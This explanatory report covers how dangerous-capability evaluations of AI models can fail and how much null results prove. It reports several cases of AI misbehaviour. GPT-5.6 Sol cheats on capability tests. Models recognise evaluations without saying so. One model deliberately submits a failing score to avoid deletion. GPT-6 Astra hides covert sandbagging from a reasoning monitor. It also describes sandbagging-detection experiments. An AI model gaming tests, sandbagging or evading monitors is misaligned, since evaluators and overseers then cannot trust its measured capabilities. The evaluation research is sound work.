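The 11.3-hour figure looks more believable because it follows the usual rule and falls within the range the tasks cover. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. But the figure is too low if GPT-5.6 Sol could have done even some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

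### A conclusion without a measurement

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

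This is closer to a forecast than to a test result. METR inferred the model's likely capabilities from what it knew about similar models, and could have reached much the same conclusion without running the time-horizon test. This reasoning is sensible when progress is steady and the threshold is far away. It is weakest when a model's capabilities jump suddenly, which is one of the main things a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to detect.

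The other benchmark scores are better evidence, although they came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. Cheating may have inflated them too, but that would mean the model's real ability was lower, which would strengthen METR's conclusion. The conclusion would be in doubt if the model had underperformed on those benchmarks, or if OpenAI had not obtained its best performance.

Later evidence fits METR's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the more capable model that followed in September did not reach even the lower threshold for self-improvement, High. This is only modest support, because that assessment also comes from the developer.

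METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR says it understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers of a favourable report produced on such terms have to consider that an unfavourable one might not have been published.

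METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators soon saw a case of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a decoy, a second copy of the hidden text on a system the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra's attacks probably didn't go undetected, because when OpenAI told it to attack the decoy, a monitor that could see its actions caught every successful attack. But the model often reasoned during these tasks about how it would be assessed,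 and especially about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so it may have held back partly because it suspected a test.

### How often models recognise a test

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. To find such cases, OpenAI has another model read the tested model's written reasoning. It acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

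How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in six artificial environments. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had three days for all its testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

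OpenAI's more realistic test used 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation, had the new model produce the next turn, and simulated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, so real work can evidently prompt evaluation awareness too.

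These figures count what models write about being tested, which may differ from what they recognise. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's own warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, although it voiced awareness less often than its predecessor.

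The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo found far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention being tested. According to Transformer, OpenAI cautioned that the model may have recognised fewer tests or may have recognised them without mentioning it.

Anthropic's later models don't show a simple trend either. Anthropic reports significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and says awareness in Mythos 5 is significant and not always voiced. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, two of Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results on whether awareness had risen in that model. Anthropic found that this awareness seemed to have only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour.

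*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents software that measures how reliably models recognise evaluations and how recognisable each evaluation is. Evaluators could use it to find and rewrite the tests that models identify most easily, though one model may still recognise a test that another does not.

Evaluators can also check whether a model's awareness of being tested changed a result. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had remarked on being tested, the reduction was about 57%. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved better only when it made such remarks, the improvement should have disappeared in this comparison. The check can't exclude cases in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

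### Trying to catch sandbagging

Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) observes, evaluators can measure it only against a model's real capability, which they may not know. If a model scores 40% on a biology test, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it could have scored 70%.

Researchers test detection methods on models they have made underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team at UK AISI prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team of three or four people tried to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They could compare each model with a weaker model they knew was honest.

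In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. It wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught that sandbagger and cleared one honest model. But it also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, so it finished with only two of the five correct.

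Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in an easier practice game, but it misled the team in the real one. An AI agent helping with the reading flagged an honest model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. Another honest model was essentially a copy of the weak model the team already trusted. The team had expected something more capable, so it mistook the model's ordinary mistakes for signs of sandbagging.

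Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The team hoped to identify sandbaggers by their much larger score gains after a new prompt, but honest models often gained as much or more, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better at detecting signs of deception. One sandbagger's readings were clearly high across many tests, but probes also reacted to harmless quirks in other models' answers, and the team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research showing that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

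The most effective detection method was to train each model on one correct answer and see how much its score rose. Both sandbaggers improved sharply, but the blue team ran out of time to test the second one, and the researchers found its gain of about 35 percentage points only after the game. The method still raised false alarms, because one honest model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The experiment had one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, which was too small to estimate how often any method would catch a sandbagger or wrongly flag an honest model.

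In a capability test, evaluators may not need to know why a model scored low. If training it on a few correct answers raises its score from 40% to 70%, they can use 70% as the better estimate of its capability, regardless of whether it had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the task. They do need to know the reason to decide whether to trust the model's results on other tests, including tests of its honesty.

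Another way clinical psychologists detect faked memory problems is to look for scores below chance. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, so someone who gets only ten right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to do badly. The models didn't score below chance, but they tended to favour particular positions in the list of options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examined this pattern by shuffling the options, but cautions that a more sophisticated model might avoid it.

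A capable model can also underperform without scoring that low. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, still far above chance. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had missed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

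### Whether ordinary models sandbag

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers had trained or instructed to underperform. The British institute found more broadly that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary. One reasonable objection is that this shows an ability to follow strange instructions, and that evaluators should worry more about small computing budgets and poor prompts. Some results support this objection. GPT-6 Astra didn't hide its sandbagging when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that its models may be harder to catch than models that come to sandbag by accident.

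But ordinary models have also underperformed without being told to. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo reported that some leading models strategically underperformed in scenarios that gave them a reason to do badly. Most tests don't give models such a reason, but a dangerous-capability evaluation might, because a high score can lead a developer to restrict or retrain the model.

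Ordinary models aren't always good at gaming a test. The news site Forkast describes one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, in which a model that appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. In about 70% of those samples, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. A model that misunderstands a test in this way could raise or lower its score, so the result is less reliable, but the error doesn't consistently hide a capability.

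The sceptic is right that deliberate underperformance shouldn't be the default explanation for a low score. None of these cases shows an ordinary model hiding a dangerous capability from evaluators before a release, but they are reason enough not to treat this as impossible. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that finding no evidence of it in the transcripts is becoming less reassuring.

A model could also sandbag without acting strategically. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training a model not to refuse might remove only its explicit refusals and leave it giving worse answers without saying so. Most serious capability tests depend on helpful-only versions, which are made with this kind of training. Checking how often such a version still refuses would not reveal the problem, so evaluators should also check whether its scores on dangerous subjects rise unusually sharply after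 a little training.

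## Calculating how much a null result proves

Suppose an agent tries ten times to reach the patient records on a simulated hospital network and fails every time. It may be unable to reach them, but an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average still has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Evaluators can calculate which success rates are unlikely given a run of failures, and then how much less they should believe that the model has the capability.

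### Zero successes in n attempts

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%. For 0 in 300 it is about 1%, and for 0 in 520 it is 0.57%. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) The "rule of three" approximates the bound by dividing three by the number of attempts, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It gives 1% for 300 attempts and 0.58% for 520, but 30% for 10, which is a little too high. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983.

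The bound after ten failures means that a model with a true success rate above 26% would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true success rate is below 26%. To calculate the probability that the model has the capability, evaluators also need to know how likely that was before the test.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often attackers can try, since 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.57% would produce about six successes. Lowering the bound also makes testing more expensive. Evaluators need 299 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%. AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs cost $10 on average, so 299 of them would cost about $3,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 299 runs at that price would cost about $50,000.

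### From a test result to a belief

If 20 of 100 new models have a dangerous capability, a developer who knows nothing else about one of them should think there is a 20% chance that it has the capability. This starting probability is called the prior. If the developer's test detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm, it will catch 12 of the 20 and miss eight. The 80 models without the capability will also produce null results, so eight of the 88 models with null results (9.1%) have the capability.

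If the test's sensitivity is 95%, it misses only one of the 20 models with the capability. Of the 81 models with a null result, one (1.2%) has the capability. In both cases, the developer could truthfully report that testers had found nothing.

The prior matters as much as the test. If half of the models had the capability, a null result from the 60% test would leave a 29% chance that a model had it. Developers can base the prior on earlier models' results and the new model's scores on related tests. Reasonable people may still choose different priors, but if they state them, others can see whether they disagree about the model or about the test. AISI says that when a safety case rests on a model's inability to do harm, confidence in it should decrease as the model's results approach the danger threshold, and the developer should explain why the evaluation was good enough.

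The same calculation is shorter in odds. A 20% chance is odds of one to four, or 0.25. The odds after a null result are the original odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a null result if the model has the capability divided by its probability if the model lacks it. A test with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms gives a null result 40% of the time when the capability is present and 100% of the time when it is absent, so the ratio is 0.4. The new odds are 0.1, which is a 9.1% chance. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was not evidence either way.

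Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to repeated tests. After n independent trials that all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

LR = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one trial produces the harmful result when the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance when the model is acceptable. In a capability test, q₁ is the sensitivity of a single trial and q₀ is its false-alarm rate.

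Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author in a security company's research group. The mathematics is standard, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it. The harm rates in the paper's examples are assumptions based on published estimates, so its general conclusions are more reliable than its exact percentages.

### Why the attack success rate is not enough

A red team might report that its method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models. If the method also appears to succeed against 90% of acceptable models, perhaps because the judge accepts any confident answer, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1. A null result is then equally likely from either kind of model, so it doesn't help evaluators tell which kind they tested. If the method appears to succeed against only 10% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and one null result divides the odds that the model is dangerous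 by nine.

Kaur calls the gap between the attack success rate (q₁) and the false-alarm rate (q₀) "discrimination". When q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, five null results in a row reduce the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of only 7.6. A single null result from the method with the same attack success rate but a 10% false-alarm rate reduces them more.

In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team caught half of the sandbagging models but also flagged every honest one, so every model it cleared was sandbagging. Someone who knew only how many sandbaggers the team caught would have badly misjudged its method.

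The problem is smaller when luck or a lenient judge can't produce a success. A model that lacks hacking ability won't steal a protected database by accident, so in a well-built network simulation q₀ is close to zero and the likelihood ratio for each trial is about 1 − q₁. Evaluators must still exclude runs in which the agent cheated. For written answers about biology, where a judge can mistake a plausible wrong answer for a correct one, they need to measure both q₀ and q₁.

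### Measuring sensitivity with a positive control

Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running their whole procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how much a null result proves.

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, so it could serve as a control for that test. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time. If another model fails all ten attempts, it is therefore probably worse at this task than Mythos Preview.

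But three successes in ten attempts is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail ten times in a row about half the time. The calculation also depends on which model is the control. The later checkpoint described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* succeeded in six of ten attempts. With that model as the control, the chance of missing the capability in ten attempts would appear to be about one in 10,000.

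A very strong control makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Evaluators mostly need to know whether the test would detect a model that has only just become dangerous, so the best control is the weakest model that has the dangerous capability.

Evaluators also need more than one control model. If a procedure detects the capability in ten out of ten control models, its sensitivity may still be as low as 74%, because the bound for zero successes also applies to zero misses. Evaluators would have to detect the capability in 59 control models without a miss to show that sensitivity was at least 95%. Running one control model 59 times is much cheaper, but it shows only how reliably the procedure detects the capability in that model.

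Sometimes no existing model can serve as a control. Before April 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, so evaluators couldn't have measured how often the test would detect a model capable of completing it. They could have measured sensitivity on an easier version and assumed that it was the same on the full test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), an early theoretical model of such testing, recommends dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities. This would also provide controls for the easier tests, since some models already pass them.

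A control is also misleading if it performs at full ability while the model under test sandbags. The measured sensitivity is then too high for that model, so the null result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume that trials are independent, so counting dependent attempts as separate trials can make a null result look much stronger than it is. Suppose five experts each spend a day attacking a model, sending 100 prompts apiece, and all of them fail. If each prompt counted as a trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.6%, based on 0 successes in 500 trials. But each expert chooses prompts after seeing how the previous ones failed, so each expert's whole campaign should count as one trial, which gives 0 successes in 5 trials and an upper bound of 45%.

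A few good expert campaigns can still be stronger evidence than 500 prompts from a list. As an invented example, an expert's campaign might succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, while each prompt on a fixed list works once in 1,000 times on a dangerous model and half as often on an acceptable one. At those rates, one failed campaign is as much evidence as about 4,400 failed prompts. To get a second independent trial, evaluators have to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed and share nothing from the first. Agents that leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did during ExploitGym, are not independent.

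Prompts from a fixed list can also be too similar to count separately. Authors of such lists often write a few templates and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the effective number of prompts like this:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ measures how closely a model's answers within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with ρ at 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a null result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

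Kaur found an example of unclear counting in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 4 in 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response would better describe what users receive, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad.

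Even a correct count applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than making the benchmarks longer.

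### Which claims a clean benchmark can support

Kaur's main table shows how many independent prompts must all produce harmless answers before a developer can make a given claim. Each column compares a riskier model, which gives harmful answers at the rate shown at the top, with a safer model that gives them half as often.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
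| The odds that this is the riskier model have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The riskier model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Getting no harmful answers on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong evidence against a model that would give one in every 100 prompts on average. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is this risky and an 80% chance that it never answers harmfully. If each prompt is an independent trial, the result reduces the 20% to about 0.1%. If the riskier model's rate is one in 1,000, the same result reduces the 20% only to about 13%, because that model would pass the test 59% of the time. At one in 10,000, it would pass 95% of the time.

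The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so none of them could support a strong claim about very rare harms. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the riskier model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, since nobody has measured the rate well.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the comparison. A developer needs 230 prompts, instead of 458, for a tenfold change in the odds when distinguishing a model with a harm rate of one in 100 from a model that never gives harmful answers. Showing that a new model is half as harmful as a predecessor with a rate of one in 100 requires about 3,679 prompts for each model, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

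How far the odds have to fall depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur calculates the required likelihood ratio, τ, as:

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If L is 100 and the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, release is justified only when the test results are at most 0.01 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If a dangerous model fails twice as often as a safe one, reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure when the dangerous model fails on one prompt in 100, and 92,097 when it fails on one in 10,000.

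Kaur also finds that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a harmful answer. If the riskier model answers one prompt in 100 harmfully, a developer who tries 520 prompts should expect about five harmful answers from it and about three from the safer model. Seeing none is strong evidence that the model is the safer one, and seeing only one is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The usual rule that one success proves more than one failure still holds, because it concerns whether a model can do something at all rather than how often it does, which is what Kaur calculates.

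### Whether null results say anything about capability

Kaur is much more pessimistic about using null results to judge capability itself. Kaur writes that if the question is whether any elicitation procedure could get the model to produce the harmful output, a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is". In that case, a developer would learn almost nothing from any number of failed attempts.

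Kaur's own formula doesn't support such a general statement. If a procedure detects the capability 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, one null result gives a ratio of 0.4 and three give 0.064. At 95% sensitivity, a single null result gives 0.05. The ratio stays near 1 only when each trial is very unlikely to reveal an existing capability. Kaur mentions rare events as the reason, but enough trials would help even then. If a capable model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 520 failures give a ratio of 0.995, while 300,000 failures give about 0.05.

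The statement is true of a capability that the procedure can't reveal no matter how many times evaluators repeat it. With 10 million tokens per attempt, a third of the minimum that AISI found for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would probably fail a thousand times in a row, and q₁ would be close to zero. The same happens if the proxy task doesn't require the dangerous skill, or if the model sandbags in every run.

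Evaluators usually don't know whether they are in this position. To represent their uncertainty, suppose that a share b of real capabilities lies completely beyond the method, and that each trial detects the rest with probability q. With no false alarms, the likelihood ratio after n null results is:

LR = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches b but never falls below it. The next table illustrates this with invented values: a 20% prior, 60% sensitivity in each trial, and b at either zero or 0.2.

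| Null results in a row | Belief if the method can reach every capability | Belief if one in five is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 4.8% |

With b at 0.2, the developer's estimate of the chance of danger can't fall below 4.8%, even after a million trials. If a mistake would be serious enough to require a likelihood ratio of 0.01, this method can't provide it, because its ratio stays above 0.2. An evaluator who ignored b would report after ten trials that the chance of danger was about one in 40,000, when it was closer to one in 20.

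A second method can lower the limit if it fails for different reasons. For example, if further training would reveal half of the capabilities that prompting could never reach, b would fall to 0.1 and the limit on belief to 2.4%. After three null results from prompting, the developer would usually gain more from training the model than from a fourth round of prompts. But adding methods doesn't help if they share a weakness. Kaur gives the example of a model that recognises tests and follows a single strategy in all of them. Adding up the evidence from each test would then overstate it, because the same strategy would have produced every result.

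Nobody has measured b for a real evaluation, and evaluators can't determine it from a method's own results. They can get some idea of it by checking how often a new method finds capabilities that the old one missed completely.

### Deciding in advance what would show absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate before they begin, run n independent trials, count the successes, and check whether that result would be very unlikely for a model at or above the threshold. A capability counts as "absent" if the model's success rate is below the threshold, so the model may still be able to do the task occasionally.

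A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. To claim with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 failures in a row, so ten failed attempts can't support the claim.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it crosses a limit they set beforehand. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 1% rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by ten. If their limit were 1/20, they could stop after 32 straight failures. If they saw one success along the way, they would need 24 more failures.

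When the capability is truly absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. This can shorten testing considerably when each run takes most of a day. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the repeated checks take some extra computing, though the reduction in trials often outweighs it. Evaluators have to set the limits in advance. If they check the results of an ordinary test after every run and stop when they like them, they will be wrong more often than their stated error rate.

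Testing for more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. If the model is at the threshold for all 20, the developer has a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. For a threshold of 1%, the developer then needs 597 straight failures for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes correction, which ranks the results before comparing them with a series of limits and is usually less demanding.

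A developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it publishes 20 separate clearances and readers may rely on any one of them. It doesn't need to if it makes only the single claim that its model has none of the 20 capabilities. If the model does have one, the developer will make that claim only if the test for that capability misses it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

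Users may send a popular model billions of requests, so behaviour that never appears in a few thousand trials can still occur every day after release. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

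An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples even a very good judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm because of false alarms alone. The figure for Olmo was much lower, which suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. False alarms alone therefore probably don't explain the Llama result.

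Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, in which harmful answers are more common, and weight each answer to correct for the difference. If an answer is 100 times as likely to come from the altered version as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of an answer. They could estimate a harm rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

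Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use a related method to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested it on more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, taken after training the altered version, typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. That is very good accuracy for so few samples, but their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. They also point out that finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show red-teamers how often it fails.

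Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study variation between requests instead. For each request, they measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even if it refuses nearly every time. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add more requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they find that it roughly follows a power law:

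−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−d)

A and d are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 produces harm 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The formula then predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could see that a dangerous request was likely to turn up after release, even though no test request produced harm more than once in 1,000 tries.

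Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer overconfident.

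A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten is still much better than treating zero observed harms as zero risk. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and forecasting for billions of requests would require extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers do adapt.

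In the misuse tests, these methods mainly measure how often safeguards fail, so a low estimate doesn't show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. They could help with capability tests where a computer can check each attempt, such as whether a model can write a working exploit.

### What a report has to state

A reader can't do any of these calculations from the sentence "testers found no dangerous capability". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report which results would rule a capability in or out, the number of questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. They should also say what evidence would disprove their conclusion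 and whether they committed to that before the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard, those for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met. None fully described its elicitation methods or gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions false. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for it, and only the Claude and o3 reports gave human scores. Each developer could therefore have improved its report by adopting a competitor's reporting practice.

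Kaur's proposed template, unlike the summary checklist in STREAM, includes how often the test detected the capability in a model known to have it. It also includes the false-alarm rate, the unit that counts as one trial, the similarity between prompts, and the likelihood ratio that follows from these numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

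A developer could fit the most important items into one paragraph. For the simulated hospital, it might read:

> We gave this checkpoint 300 independent attempts to reach the patient records, with its safeguards off and 50 million tokens per attempt. It never succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1%. The same full procedure detected the ability in 18 of 20 models known to have it and in none of 20 known to lack it. We had agreed beforehand that one success would disprove our claim. The agent had no internet access, and we did not train it on the task.

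A reader who put the chance of danger at 20% before the test can lower it to about 2.4% after a null result, assuming the test has 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. If she more cautiously assumes 72% sensitivity, about the lowest consistent with 18 detections in 20, she gets 6.5%. The last sentence of the report describes what the method might be unable to detect, so she can choose her own value for b.

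Some of these details could help an attacker, especially example questions and descriptions of elicitation methods that worked. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The number of trials and the detection rate on control models, which readers need first, would rarely have to be withheld.

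## Deciding what to do when a capability cannot be ruled out

Suppose that after 300 failed attempts on the simulated hospital, a developer puts the chance that its model can reach the patient records at 2.4%, or at 6.5% on more cautious assumptions. It still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. It could follow a permissive rule and treat the capability as absent until someone shows that it is present, or follow a precautionary rule and treat it as present until the evidence rules it out. Both rules lead to the same decision when a model clearly succeeds or falls far short, but they lead to different decisions when the evidence is in between.

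### What each rule costs when it is wrong

In the invented group of 100 models, 20 had a dangerous capability, and a test with 60% sensitivity missed eight of them. Under the permissive rule, a developer would release those eight with only ordinary protections. Under the precautionary rule, with no better test available, it would put strong protections on all 88 models with null results, including 80 that didn't need them. The permissive rule is better only if releasing one unprotected dangerous model does less than ten times the harm of needlessly restricting a harmless one. If the danger is a biological weapon, the harm could easily be far greater than that.

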